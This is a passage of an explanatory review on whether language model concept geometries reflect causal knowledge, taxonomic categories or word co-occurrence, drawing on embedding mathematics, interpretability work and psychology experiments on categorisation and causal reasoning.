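# Do Language Model Concept Geometries Encode Causal Structure or Mere Co-occurrence?

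## What it means for a concept geometry to reflect causes, categories or associations

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. It represents each word as a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers. The distances, angles and directions among the vectors that stand for concepts make up the model's concept geometry. This geometry interests researchers because it often matches things people know. For example, the names of European capitals lie near one another, and the step from *man* to *woman* is roughly the step from *king* to *queen*. Researchers disagree about how much of the geometry reflects knowledge of the world and how much records which words appear near each other.

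Concepts can be "similar" in several ways, and two vectors could lie close together for any of them, so closeness alone does not show how the concepts are related. A *dog* and a *wolf* are the same kind of thing. A *dog* and a *bone* have almost nothing in common, but they belong to the same scene. *Smoking* and *cancer* are related because one causes the other. Smoking also stains the fingers, so *stained fingers* and *cancer* tend to occur together, even though cleaning the fingers would not prevent cancer.

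### From words to vectors

The simplest way to turn a word into a vector is to count its neighbours. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, give an example with counts from Wikipedia, which record how often each word on the left occurs near each word along the top:

| | pie | data | computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| digital | 5 | 1683 | 1670 |
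| information | 5 | 3982 | 3325 |

Each row is a vector. To compare two rows, one multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results, which gives the inner product. A table of the inner products between all pairs of vectors in a set is a Gram matrix. The raw inner product favours common words, because their counts are larger, so researchers usually divide it by the lengths of the two vectors:

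cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It is 0.996 for *digital* and *information*, although the counts for *information* are about twice as large, and 0.018 for *cherry* and *information*.

Counting a word's neighbours gives information about its meaning because words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar surroundings. Linguists described this regularity in the 1950s, and it is now called the distributional hypothesis. A reader who doesn't know the word *ongchoi*, but reads that it is sautéed with garlic and served over rice, will guess that it is a leafy green. Later methods learn the vectors instead of counting. Skip-gram, one of the two algorithms in the 2013 word2vec software, goes through a text and moves the vector for *apricot* towards that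 of a neighbour such as *jam*, and away from those of randomly chosen words.

A modern language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a learned vector for each, called its embedding. As Jurafsky and Martin describe, the vectors then pass through a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more, and each layer mixes in information from the tokens that came before. The vector that the model computes for a token at a given layer is its hidden state. The word *bank* always has the same embedding, but its hidden states can differ depending on whether the earlier text mentions a pond or a loan. After the last layer, the model takes the inner product of the last hidden state with another learned vector for each token in the vocabulary, called its unembedding, and uses the resulting scores to compute the probability of each possible next token. A single model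 therefore has several concept geometries, one among its embeddings, one among its unembeddings and one at every layer in between, and a finding about one may not hold for the others.

### Appearing together and keeping the same company

Two words have first-order co-occurrence when they appear near each other in text, as *dog* and *bone* do. They have second-order co-occurrence when they appear with the same other words, even if they never appear near each other. *Wrote* is a first-order associate of *book* and a second-order associate of *said*. The difference matters most for words that are alternatives for the same place in a sentence. A writer who has chosen *oculist* doesn't need *eye-doctor*, and *Semantic Similarity from Natural Language and Ontology Analysis* (2017) points out that similar words may never appear in the same short stretch of text, in which case a measure of first-order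 co-occurrence misses them. On the other hand, *Effects of High-Order Co-occurrences on Word Semantic Similarities* (2008), which used a huge corpus of children's texts, concludes that how often two words appear together probably overestimates how similar they are.

Two words may share no neighbours, but their neighbours may have neighbours in common. *Second-order Co-occurrence Sensitivity of Skip-Gram with Negative Sampling* (2019) describes an experiment with artificial word pairs of this kind. A table of weighted counts showed no similarity between the paired words, but the learned skip-gram vectors did. (The paper uses "first-order overlap" for having the same neighbours, which is usually called second-order co-occurrence, as above.) So learned vectors can place two words close together even if the words never appear in the same sentence and share no neighbours.

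The result also depends on how many surrounding words the researcher chooses to count as "near". Jurafsky and Martin cite an experiment with skip-gram vectors for *Hogwarts*, the school in the Harry Potter books. When only the two words on either side counted, the closest vectors were those of other things in the same category, fictional schools such as *Sunnydale*. When five words on either side counted, the closest were those of words associated with Hogwarts in the stories, such as *Dumbledore*, *Malfoy* and *half-blood*.

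### Kinds, scenes and causes

Psychologists call a relation taxonomic when it holds between things of the same kind, such as a dog and a wolf, or between a kind and its subkind, such as bird and robin. *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models* (2026) ties taxonomic relations to substitution, since words for things of one kind can often replace each other in a sentence. A thematic relation holds between things that play complementary parts in the same event or scene, like the dog and leash in *A Pupillometric Examination of Cognitive Control in Taxonomic and Thematic Semantic Memory*. A causal relation is a directed relation in the world, in which changing the cause would change the effect but changing the effect would not change the cause.

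Second-order co-occurrence tends to yield kinds and first-order co-occurrence tends to yield scenes, though not always. *Semantic Relatedness and Taxonomic Word Embeddings* (Kacmajor, Klubička and colleagues, 2020) draws roughly this parallel, and the *Hogwarts* neighbours fit it.

Jones and Golonka (2012), in *Different influences on lexical priming for integrative, thematic, and taxonomic relations*, compared 78 thematic and 85 taxonomic word pairs on two measures. The first was the number of Google hits for the exact pair, on a logarithmic scale. Taxonomic pairs averaged 5.53 and thematic pairs 5.06, although taxonomic pairs should have scored low if words of the same kind merely replaced each other in text. The second was the cosine from latent semantic analysis, an older method that builds word vectors from the texts in which each word occurs. Taxonomic pairs averaged 0.38 and thematic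 pairs 0.33, which was not a reliable difference. The comparison is limited because Jones and Golonka left out strongly associated pairs, which may have removed many of the best thematic examples, and because an exact phrase is a much narrower test than two words appearing in the same paragraph. Still, words of the same kind, such as "cats" and "dogs", plainly do appear together in text.

Taxonomic and thematic relations also overlap. Ice cream and cake are both desserts, and they are often served together at parties. Kacmajor and colleagues give doctor and nurse as a thematic pair, though both are also medical professions. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2019), in *Co-activation of Taxonomic and Thematic Relations in Spoken Word Comprehension*, tried to find pairs that were purely taxonomic, such as *ear* and *tooth* (same kind), or purely thematic, such as *ear* and *phone* (same scene). But when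 people rated the pairs from 1 to 7, the thematic pairs scored 4.09 on *taxonomic* relatedness and the taxonomic pairs scored 3.52 on *thematic* relatedness, well above the scores of about 1.2 to 1.4 for unrelated pairs.

An experimenter can partly avoid this problem by testing the relations against each other. *Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling* (2026) tests whether *dog* has a higher cosine similarity to a word in the same category, such as *cat*, than to a word from another category that belongs to the same scene. The paper notes that models built on word distributions often fail to make this distinction.

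Causal relations are harder to isolate because many causes and effects occur in the same scenes. *Episodic Specificity in Acquiring Thematic Knowledge of Novel Words from Descriptive Episodes* counts "temporal, spatial, causal, or functional relations" as thematic. *Differentiation of the Contribution of Familiarity and Recollection to the Old/New Effects* puts *joke* and *laugh*, a cause and its effect, in the same class as *lamp* and *table*, which are merely found in the same place. Smoking and cancer are also thematically related in this sense, since they occur together in news stories, warning labels and visits to the doctor. We would expect a high cosine between them whether the geometry tracked causes or scenes. The informative cases are pairs that go together without either causing the other, such as lamp and table or stained fingers and cancer, and causes and effects that writers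 seldom mention together.

### Three meanings of "causal"

Papers on language models use "causal" in several unrelated senses. The most important here is the one above, in which smoking causes cancer.

Altering a hidden state can change a model's output, but this causal effect inside the network does not show that the model represents causes in the world. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) describes a well-known case in which researchers strengthened a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet and the model began to produce text related to the bridge. A direction for *cancer* could affect the next word just as strongly in a model that had no information about what causes cancer.

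The causal inner product is a technical device from Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. It answers a real problem with cosines. Write λ(x) for the last hidden state after a text x (Park and colleagues call this an "embedding", a wider use of the word than the one above) and γ(y) for the unembedding of a word y. The model's probabilities obey

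P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y)).

If we multiply every γ(y) by an invertible matrix A, and every λ(x) by the transpose of A's inverse, the two changes cancel in each product. Every probability stays the same, but the angles among the unembeddings can change. Because training depends only on the probabilities, it gives no reason to prefer one set of angles over another, so an ordinary cosine between unembeddings has no guaranteed meaning.

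Park and colleagues propose to choose the inner product that puts "causally separable" concepts at right angles. Two concepts are separable if each can vary while the other stays fixed. Male/female and English/French pass this test, because all four combinations exist: *king*, *queen*, *roi*, *reine*. English/French and English/Russian do not. In practice one estimates the inner product from Σ, the covariance of the unembeddings over the vocabulary, and *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) restates it in a form equivalent to

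⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Σ⁻¹ γ′.

The name comes from how this work defines a concept. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024), which extends the method to hierarchies such as animal, mammal and dog, defines a concept as a variable that the preceding text causes and that in turn causes the output. These causes run from prompt to next word, so the construction gives no information about causes in the world, such as whether smoking causes cancer. Lee and colleagues caution that the proofs cover only the last layer. They also note that even random vectors are nearly orthogonal in spaces with so many dimensions, so orthogonality alone is weak evidence of structure.

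Readers will also meet the phrase "causal language model". It means only that the model works from left to right.

### Where the geometry comes from, what it mirrors and whether the model uses it

Studies of concept geometry answer three different questions, and much of the disagreement comes from running them together:

- Which statistics of the training text produce the geometry?
- Which relations in the world does the geometry mirror?
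- Does the model use the geometry when it produces an answer?

Co-occurrence is a possible source of a concept geometry, and causal structure is one kind of relation that the geometry might reflect, so the two are compatible. The vectors for *dog* and *wolf*, for example, may lie close together because the two words appear in similar contexts, which is second-order co-occurrence, but the relation between them is taxonomic. Causes can work the same way. People write about smoking and cancer together partly because one leads to the other, so a geometry that came entirely from co-occurrence could still match some causal links. A match with a causal map therefore would not show that the model had drawn on anything beyond co-occurrence. How often words occur together in the text can also distort which relations the geometry reflects. Lee and colleagues list a study of the models GPT-J and OLMo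 that found linear representations for relations whose words often occur together, such as country and capital, but none for rarer pairings such as company and chief executive, even though companies have chief executives as surely as countries have capitals.

Researchers often use representational similarity analysis (RSA) to find out what a geometry reflects. They make a table of the similarities between all pairs of concepts in a model, make a second table from another source, such as people's ratings, and correlate the two. RSA compares only the pattern of relations among concepts, so the vectors themselves need not match anything. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) traces this idea to Shepard and Chipman, who named it "second-order isomorphism" in 1970. The term is unrelated to second-order co-occurrence. How specific a conclusion a strong correlation supports depends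 on what the second table measures. Ratings of general relatedness, for example, don't separate concepts that belong to the same category from concepts that appear in the same scenes.

Similarity between whole vectors can also miss a relation that people notice at once. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025) compared sentences that differed in who acted and who was acted upon. When the syntax was the same, sentences with the roles reversed were more alike in the hidden states than sentences that kept the roles, while people's judgements were more sensitive to the roles. This result concerns similarity across a whole layer, so a small part of the network might still encode the roles.

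Researchers use probes to look for such parts. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from hidden states, such as whether a text is in French. If it succeeds, the hidden states contain that information or something correlated with it. Park, Choe and Veitch point out that if the French texts in a collection are mostly about men, a probe for French could rely partly on signs of maleness.

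To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers change a hidden state, often by adding a vector that represents a concept, and check whether the output changes as expected. Another approach, property induction, uses only the model's answers. Researchers state that one thing has a new property and test which other things the model attributes it to. Given that dogs carry a certain enzyme, a model that relies on categories should attribute it to wolves more readily than to bones.

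Evidence that a model uses a direction does not establish which relation the direction encodes. Suppose that adding a *smoking* vector to a hidden state makes the word *cancer* more likely. The model's output then depends on that direction, but the result is the same whether the direction encodes smoking as a cause of cancer or only an association between two words that often appear together.

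## Experiments on people: categories, shared events and causal knowledge

Psychologists had to distinguish people's knowledge of categories, shared events and causes long before anyone examined the hidden states of a language model. They designed tasks in which each type of relation leads to a different answer. Their results also provide a baseline for judging whether a model arranges concepts as people do.

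### Choosing between kinds and scenes

In a triad task, a participant sees one item and picks which of two others goes best with it. Lin's *Thematic relations in adults' concepts and categorization* gives the example of *bees*, with *flies* and *honey* as the options. *Flies* is the taxonomic choice and *honey* is the thematic one.

Psychologists had often found that children group things by scene and adults by kind. Lin and Murphy (2001), in *Thematic relations in adults' concepts*, ran ten experiments on adults and found that scenes influence them too, provided the thematic relation is meaningful and easy to notice. Scenes affected how people sorted items into categories, checked whether something belonged to a category, and inferred the properties of one thing from those of another. The inferences matter most here because a person who expects two things from one scene to share a new property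 is using the scene to predict something about the world, whereas someone might group bees with honey just because the pair comes to mind easily.

The choice of materials strongly affects whether people group things by kind or by theme. Lawson, Chang and Wills (2017), in *Free classification of large sets of everyday objects is more thematic than taxonomic*, report that Lin and Murphy found 17% less thematic matching when adults saw pictures as well as words, perhaps because things of one kind tend to look alike. They also describe a 2001 experiment by Murphy with nine pictures, which people could sort into three kinds (vehicles, professions and locations) or three scenes (travel by aeroplane, by boat and by car). Most people sorted by scene. When Murphy replaced the locations with animals, the pictures still formed three kinds but no longer fitted neatly into three scenes, and most people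 sorted by kind. Earlier experiments may have found that adults prefer to sort by kind because the experimenters had picked items that were easier to sort that way.

To avoid hand-picked sets, Lawson and colleagues gave adults 140 to 150 varied everyday objects and let them make as many groups as they liked. In the first experiment, 30 people made an average of 21 groups each, with names such as "bathroom", "nature", "animals" and "tools". Five raters then scored every group from 0 (no structure) to 9 for how well its objects formed a kind and how well they formed a scene. The groups averaged 4.97 as scenes and 3.56 as kinds. Over the whole study, 80 of 81 people sorted more by scene than by kind, and people still made many scene-based groups when told to sort by kind.

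Scenes may not dominate everything people know. The first groups people made fit kinds and scenes equally well, and the thematic groups mostly came later. When Lawson and colleagues asked people for a single word in response to each item, most answers were taxonomic. They suggest that people know more thematic relations than taxonomic ones, but that each thematic relation is weaker. A large sorting task and a word-association task can therefore give opposite impressions of the same knowledge.

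Similarity ratings have a related problem. When asked which pair is more similar, people often choose things that merely go together, such as an egg and a spatula, over things that share more features. *Similarity is as similarity does* critically examines whether such choices show that association is part of similarity. If people sometimes judge similarity by thinking of scenes where both things appear, their ratings mix association with shared features, as ratings of general relatedness do.

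Estes, Golonka and Jones, in their 2011 chapter *Thematic Thinking*, argued that thematic relations are a distinct way of organising knowledge. On their account, a thematic relation depends on what things do together, not on the features each has by itself. It also differs from association, because people can recognise a thematic relation they have never met before. A reader who has never seen *spoon* and *paint tin* in the same sentence can still work out that the spoon could prise off the lid. Co-occurrence counts are therefore only a rough measure of thematic knowledge.

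In 2017 Mirman, Landrigan and Britt reviewed evidence from behaviour, computer models and the brain, and concluded that people have two distinct semantic systems, one for shared categories and one for shared events. They gave two reasons why the systems might develop separately. First, different features matter for each. Colour and shape, for example, are more useful for identifying what kind of thing an object is than for identifying its part in an event. Second, the processing differs, since comparing the features of a dog and a bear is a different task from combining a dog and a leash into a walk.

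### One system in the brain or two

Evidence for two systems came from people with brain damage. Schwartz and colleagues (2011), in *Neuroanatomical dissociation for taxonomic and thematic knowledge in the human brain*, collected the picture-naming errors of 86 people with language impairments after a stroke. For a picture of an apple, "pear" is a taxonomic error and "worm" a thematic one. Once the researchers removed the variation that the two error rates shared, taxonomic errors were associated with damage to the anterior temporal lobe, and thematic errors with damage to the temporoparietal cortex, further back, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. On the "dual-hub" account, these regions store taxonomic and thematic knowledge respectively.

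Other researchers explain the same errors with a single store of knowledge. In their account, controlled semantic cognition, the anterior temporal lobe holds both types of knowledge, and other regions select what suits the task. A patient who calls an apple a "worm" may therefore have lost no knowledge. *Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition* argues that people with poor control over this selection have trouble suppressing competing ideas that come to mind, which can include things associated with the pictured object.

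Thompson, Davey and colleagues (2017), in *Semantic control deficits impair understanding of thematic relationships more than object identity*, tested the two accounts on 11 stroke patients. Patients who had lost a store of thematic knowledge should have trouble with strong links, such as dog and bone, as well as weak ones, such as dog and beach. Patients who lacked control should have more trouble with weak links, because finding them requires setting aside stronger associations. The patients had particular difficulty with the weak links. Healthy volunteers showed the same pattern when they did a demanding memory task at the same time. Since the volunteers' knowledge was intact, a shortage of control can produce at least part of the pattern by itself.

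This result doesn't show that thematic relations always need more control than taxonomic ones, because Thompson and colleagues compared thematic links with identifying objects, such as matching a picture of a dog to the word *dalmatian*, which is easier than finding what two different animals have in common. *A Pupillometric Examination of Cognitive Control in Taxonomic and Thematic Semantic Memory* describes a fairer comparison, in which 60 participants judged whether pairs of words were related while a camera recorded their pupils, which widen with mental effort. Weakly related pairs took more effort than strongly related ones, taxonomic pairs took more effort than thematic ones, and weak taxonomic pairs were especially demanding. Much of the need for control therefore seems to depend on how strong the relation is.

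Studies of healthy brains have given mixed results. Jackson, Hoffman and colleagues (2015), in *The Nature and Neural Correlates of Semantic Association versus Conceptual Similarity*, scanned people as they matched *vase* either to *tulip*, which goes with it, or to *bucket*, which is a similar kind of object. Both tasks engaged the same core network, including the anterior temporal lobe, and the small differences between them disappeared once the researchers accounted for response times. They also cite a comparison in which patients with semantic dementia, a disease that wastes the anterior temporal lobe, did worse at identifying associations than similarities. This is hard to explain if that region stores only knowledge of what kind of thing an object is.

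*Dissociations in semantic cognition* (Teige, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2019) reports evidence for both accounts from recordings of the brain's magnetic fields, which change too fast for an ordinary scanner to follow. As the dual-hub account predicts, the anterior temporal lobe responded more to taxonomic pairs and a region further back responded more to thematic pairs, even when the pairs were equally difficult. As the single-store account predicts, the anterior temporal lobe also responded more to strong thematic pairs than to weak ones, while the region further back responded more to the weak ones.

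Thye, Hoffman and Mirman (2025), in *Neural correlates of social and thematic semantics in autistic and non-autistic adults*, again found partial support for the dual-hub account. They scanned 48 autistic and non-autistic adults and found no differences in brain response between the two groups. The angular gyrus, part of the temporoparietal cortex, was more active for thematic pairs, as the account predicts. But the anterior temporal lobe was about equally active for both types of pair, and one part of the left angular gyrus was more active for taxonomic pairs. The evidence so far suggests that the anterior temporal lobe handles both relations and that some areas further back specialise in thematic ones. It doesn't support two entirely separate stores.

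Teige and colleagues measured their word pairs with word2vec and found almost the same average similarity for taxonomic pairs (0.324) and strong thematic pairs (0.327). People, however, rated the physical similarity of the taxonomic pairs at 5.00 out of 7 and that of the strong thematic pairs at 1.49. Thye and colleagues matched their taxonomic and thematic pairs on the cosine similarity of word vectors, and people's brains still responded differently to the two types. Two relations that people clearly distinguish can therefore have the same similarity score. For other word pairs, the scores do differ. Jackson and colleagues chose their pairs using latent semantic analysis, and on that measure their associated pairs averaged 0.474 while their similar pairs, such as vase and bucket, averaged 0.045.

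### Rehder's causal-model theory

These experiments don't isolate causal knowledge, because psychologists usually count cause and effect as one of the thematic relations. Research on causal knowledge has often studied how people think the features of a single category depend on one another. In *Causal Categorization with Bayes Nets*, Rehder gives the example that people believe birds nest in trees because they can fly. An animal that nests in trees but can't fly may therefore seem a less plausible bird than one that nests on the ground and can't fly, such as an ostrich, even though the ostrich has fewer of the typical features.

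On the causal-model theory that Rehder (1999), in *A Causal-Model Theory of Categorization*, proposed, people carry a causal model of a category in their heads. They judge an object to be a good member to the extent that this model would be likely to produce its particular combination of features. The simplest model has one cause, A, and one effect, B, and needs three numbers:

- c is the probability that a member of the category has A.
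- m is the strength of the link, the probability that A, when present, brings about B.
- b is the background rate, the probability that something other than A brings about B.

When A is present, B is missing only if both A and the background causes fail to produce it, which has probability (1 − m)(1 − b). So B is present with probability 1 − (1 − m)(1 − b) = m + b − mb. *A Context-Dependent Bayesian Account for Causal-Based Categorization* (Marchant, Quillien and Chaigneau, 2023) gives the formulas for all four combinations. The table below shows the results for c = 0.75, m = 0.75 and b = 0.2. The last column shows what the probabilities would be if the two features were independent but each was just as common overall.

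| Features of the object | Formula | With the causal link | Without any link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | c(m + b − mb) | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Cause only | c(1 − m)(1 − b) | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Effect only | (1 − c)b | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Neither | (1 − c)(1 − b) | 0.20 | 0.09 |

With the causal link, an object with neither feature (0.20) is a better member than an object with the cause alone (0.15). Counting shared features can't predict this, because the object with the cause has one typical feature and the other object has none. *Modulating the coherence effect in causal-based processing* (Marchant and Chaigneau, 2020) gives the example of tropical frogs whose poison causes bright skin. A frog that is neither poisonous nor bright fits this causal link, but a poisonous frog with dull skin doesn't. Psychologists call this preference for causally consistent combinations the coherence effect.

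Rehder tested the theory on data from three experiments with 630 students in all. The students learned about invented categories such as Kehoe Ants, whose blood is high in iron sulfate, which causes a hyperactive immune system. Some students learned that one feature caused the other three, some learned that three features caused the fourth, and some learned no causal links. They then rated how well every possible combination of the four features fitted the category. Rehder compared the ratings with three kinds of model: causal models, a prototype model that measures similarity to a typical member, and a context model that measures similarity to all the examples a person remembers.

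When students had learned causal links, the causal models always fitted best. In one experiment, the typical error for categories with three causes and one effect was 0.018 for the causal model, 0.067 for the context model and 0.090 for the prototype model, on a scale from 0 to 1. All the models had the same number of adjustable parameters, so the causal models' better fit wasn't due to greater flexibility. When students had learned no causal links, the similarity models mostly fitted about as well as the causal ones.

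### What the ratings show about direction

*Causal Categorization with Bayes Nets* describes an experiment in which 108 students read about invented categories, such as Lake Victoria Shrimp, but never saw any examples. Students who had learned that one feature causes three others rated an object with none of the features 60.0 out of 100 and an object with only the cause 44.5. This order matches the prediction in the worked example.

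Students who had learned no causal links also rated the object without any features slightly higher, at 70.7 against 67.0. They hardly used the features at all, rating even an object with all four at only 75.6. Causal knowledge widened the gap from about 4 points to about 15.

The results for three causes and one effect are more striking. An object with all three causes but not the effect received 33.8 points, less than half of the 70.0 for an object with none of the four features. Without causal knowledge, people gave the same two objects 72.2 and 70.7. A person who counted typical features would have ranked the first object well above the second, the reverse of how people with causal knowledge ranked them.

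Comparing these two types of category also tests whether people care about the direction of a cause. In both types, one central feature is linked to three others, and only the direction of the links differs. A person who had learned only that linked features go together would treat the two types alike. Three effects of one cause should tend to appear together, even though none causes another, because they all depend on the same thing, whereas three independent causes of one effect have no such reason to appear together. The students' ratings reflected this difference.

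They also reflected a subtler one. An effect needs only one cause to explain it, so a second or third cause should add less. Students who had learned of three causes and one effect gave an object with the effect alone 26.3 points. One cause raised the rating to about 57, two to about 74 and all three to 91. The first cause more than doubled the rating, and each further cause added a smaller proportion. When one feature caused three others, each additional effect raised the rating by roughly the same proportion. Rehder points out that a model that only adds a bonus for each intact link can't explain this difference, because it treats the links as symmetric.

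### Do causes weigh more than effects?

In 2000, Ahn and colleagues proposed the causal status hypothesis, a simpler rule in which a feature matters more for category membership the more it causes other features. In one of their examples, imaginary animals called roobans eat fruit, which makes their feet sticky, and the sticky feet let them build nests in trees. People judged a rooban that didn't eat fruit to be a worse example of the category than one that lacked only the nest.

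When one feature causes three others, Rehder's results fit this rule. Students gave 39.4 points to an object that lacked only the cause and about 64 to one that lacked only one effect. But the rule fails when three features cause one. Students gave about 74 points to an object that lacked one of the causes and 33.8 to one that lacked only the effect. Causal-model theory explains both cases, because losing the central feature breaks three links and losing any other feature breaks one.

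The theory does not fully account for even the simplest case, with one cause and one effect. In their second experiment, Marchant and colleagues described an invented flu in which a blood protein causes breathing difficulties, and told some participants that the protein has this effect in 75% of cases. They asked one group whether each combination of features was to be *expected* in a case of the flu, and another group whether the case *belonged* to the category. People asked what to expect preferred a case with neither the protein nor the breathing difficulties to one with the protein alone, as the theory predicts, but people asked about category membership preferred the case with the protein alone.

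Marchant and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. The formulas above give a likelihood, the probability of the features if the object belongs to the category. A question about membership asks for something else, the probability that the object belongs to the category given its features:

P(category | features) = P(features | category) P(category) / P(features).

That probability also depends on how common the features are outside the category. Suppose that half the objects a person sees belong to the category, and that objects outside it have each feature independently one time in ten. The probability of having neither feature is then 0.20 under the causal model and 0.81 outside the category, so an object with neither has a 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.81), or about 0.20, chance of belonging. The probability of having the cause alone is 0.15 under the model and 0.09 outside, so an object with only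 the cause has a 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.09), or about 0.63, chance of belonging. The table compares these results with people's average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Features | Likelihood | Rating: "expected?" | Probability of membership | Rating: "belongs?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.60 | 6.73 | 0.98 | 6.42 |
| Cause only | 0.15 | 4.27 | 0.63 | 4.17 |
| Effect only | 0.05 | 3.73 | 0.36 | 3.33 |
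| Neither | 0.20 | 5.09 | 0.20 | 2.50 |

The ratings for each question follow the same order as the matching probabilities. The people who judged membership may therefore have used the same causal model to answer a different question. Merely counting features, with a little extra weight for the cause, would not explain why people gave a case with only the cause a lower membership rating (3.00 instead of 4.17) when they had read that the protein *always* causes breathing difficulties. But each group had only about a dozen people, and their ratings varied widely.

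Marchant and Chaigneau had already found the same effect of wording with 48 students. Nearly all of the difference between the two questions came from objects with neither feature. They warn that some similarity models predict a small coherence effect, so a small effect in membership ratings doesn't prove that people are reasoning about causes. The large effect found when people say what they would expect is much better evidence.

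### How expertise changes sorting

The participants in these experiments learned causal links from a few sentences, whereas specialists have spent years learning the links in their field, which changes what they consider alike. In 2012 Rottman, Gentner and Goldwater gave students short descriptions of real phenomena that differed both in subject, such as biology or economics, and in causal structure. One structure was the causal chain, in which one event leads to another, which leads to a third. Another was negative feedback, in which a change sets off a process that counteracts it, as a rise in body temperature sets off sweating. A student could therefore group sweating by subject, with other facts about the body, or by causal structure, with a rise in prices that reduces demand and so brings prices down again.

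Students new to the physical sciences sorted the descriptions mainly by subject, while students with advanced training sorted them mainly by causal structure. Descriptions of sweating and of prices can share a causal structure but have little vocabulary in common, so a person can't match them by noticing which words usually go together. Because the study compared existing groups of students, it can't rule out that people who notice causal structure are more likely to study science in the first place.

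Experts don't all organise a field in the same way, so there is no single expert view against which to compare a model. Lawson and colleagues describe a study by Medin and colleagues in which two groups of fishing experts living in the same area sorted 44 species of fish. Their groupings were similar overall, but Native American experts made more use of ecological facts such as shared habitat, and European American experts were more likely to sort by biological class. In another study, American undergraduates and indigenous Guatemalans both sorted about 40 mammals roughly according to scientific taxonomy, but the Guatemalans relied more on ecological relations to explain their groups.

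In 2003, Shafto and Coley asked commercial fishermen and university students to sort sea creatures and then to reason about them. The students relied mostly on how similar the creatures seemed, while the fishermen also used their knowledge of ecology. In the second part, a property induction task, both groups went by similarity when the property was unspecified. When it was a disease, the students still went by similarity, but the fishermen considered how it might pass from one creature to another, for instance through the food chain.

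The expert fishermen therefore used different relations for different questions, instead of replacing one fixed arrangement of sea creatures with a better one. A single table of similarities can't capture this, since it contains just one number for each pair.

### Diseases, genes and food webs

Shafto, Kemp and colleagues turned this observation into a mathematical model in 2008. They assumed that a species can catch a disease from an outside source or by eating an infected species. Like Rehder's model, theirs has a background rate and a probability that a cause produces its effect, but its causal links run between species.

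Suppose that in a food web where herring eat plankton, each species has a 10% chance of catching the disease from outside, and eating infected prey transmits it 60% of the time. If plankton have the disease, the chance that herring have it is 1 − (0.4 × 0.9), or 64%. The probability that both species have the disease is 0.10 × 0.64 = 0.064, and the probability that only herring have it is 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09. If herring have the disease, the chance that plankton have it is therefore 0.064 / (0.064 + 0.09), or about 42%. The model predicts more confident inferences from prey to predator than from predator to prey.

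Shafto and colleagues compared people's judgements with the food-web model and with a taxonomic model, in which closely related species tend to share properties. In one experiment, participants learned an unfamiliar food web among species whose family relations they already knew, and then made inferences about either a disease or a gene. The food-web model predicted only their answers about diseases, and the taxonomic model predicted only their answers about genes. People can therefore learn both structures for the same species and use the one that suits the property. This is strong evidence that they use causal links when they reason, because if they relied only on general relatedness, their answers would have followed the same pattern for both properties.

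### Can learned covariation explain these results?

Timothy Rogers and James McClelland doubted that such results require explicit causal theories. In their 2004 book *Semantic Cognition*, they studied a small neural network that took the name of a thing and a type of relation as input. Given *canary* and *can*, for example, it learned to produce *fly* and *sing*. The network received no rules about causes and learned by adjusting its connections whenever its answers were wrong.

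Wings, feathers and flight occur together in many animals, and such a network learns sets of features like these early and relies on them heavily. Rogers and McClelland called this pattern of co-occurrence *coherent covariation*. A feature that seems important because it causes others usually varies with them too, so a network that has learned only the covariation will also rely on it heavily. The network can also generalise differently for different relations, because the relation is one of its inputs. Rogers and McClelland argued that many findings psychologists had attributed to causal theories could arise this way.

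The reply works well for some of the evidence above. A network that had seen enough examples of diseases and genes could learn that diseases follow food webs and genes follow families. It could even learn the asymmetry between predator and prey, because 64% and 42% are just two conditional probabilities in the same data. An asymmetric inference therefore doesn't prove causal knowledge. The data also differ between three effects of one cause and three causes of one effect, because different features go together in each case.

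Rehder's experiments are harder for it to explain. In one, students saw training examples in which the features were *uncorrelated*, but their ratings still followed the causal links they had read about. In another, students saw no examples. A network trained only on the examples would have had no covariation to learn from. It would need to have learned beforehand, from many other cases, what usually follows when a sentence states that one thing causes another. This is possible, and people have also had years of practice with such sentences. But a network that can use a new causal statement to form the right expectations about unseen objects has learned something more general than which features occur together in a particular category.

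Covariation also has a limit that more examples can't remove. In the worked example, A caused B and the four combinations had probabilities of 0.60, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.20. A model in which B causes A gives the same four probabilities if B is present 65% of the time, the link has a strength of about 0.87 and the background rate of A is about 0.43. No number of observed objects could therefore show which model is right.

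The two models differ only in what happens when somebody changes a feature. If an experimenter gave every object feature A, then B would be present in 80% of them if A causes B, and in 65%, as before, if B causes A. A network that had learned only which features occur together could not tell which figure was right. Rogers and McClelland also suggested that networks could learn about causes from sequences of events. Sequences can supply some of the missing information, especially when they include a person's own actions and what followed.

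## Mathematical derivations of concept geometry from word co-occurrence

Researchers can calculate the geometry of word2vec-type word vectors directly from counts of which words appear near each other, whereas Rogers and McClelland had to train a network to find out what it could learn from covariation. The calculated geometry includes structures that look like knowledge of the world, such as the cycle of the months, the map of the United States and the division of living things into plants and animals. Co-occurrence is therefore enough to produce these structures, although a large language model may acquire its geometry in another way.

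### From counts to a normalised matrix

The calculation starts from all the pairs of words that appear near each other in a body of text. Write P(i, j) for the share of these pairs that consist of words i and j, and P(i) for how common word i is overall. If words fell at random, P(i, j) would equal P(i)P(j). The ratio

R = P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))

therefore compares how often two words appear together with how often they would do so by chance. This corrects for the fact that common words appear near everything. The logarithm of R is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, of the two words.

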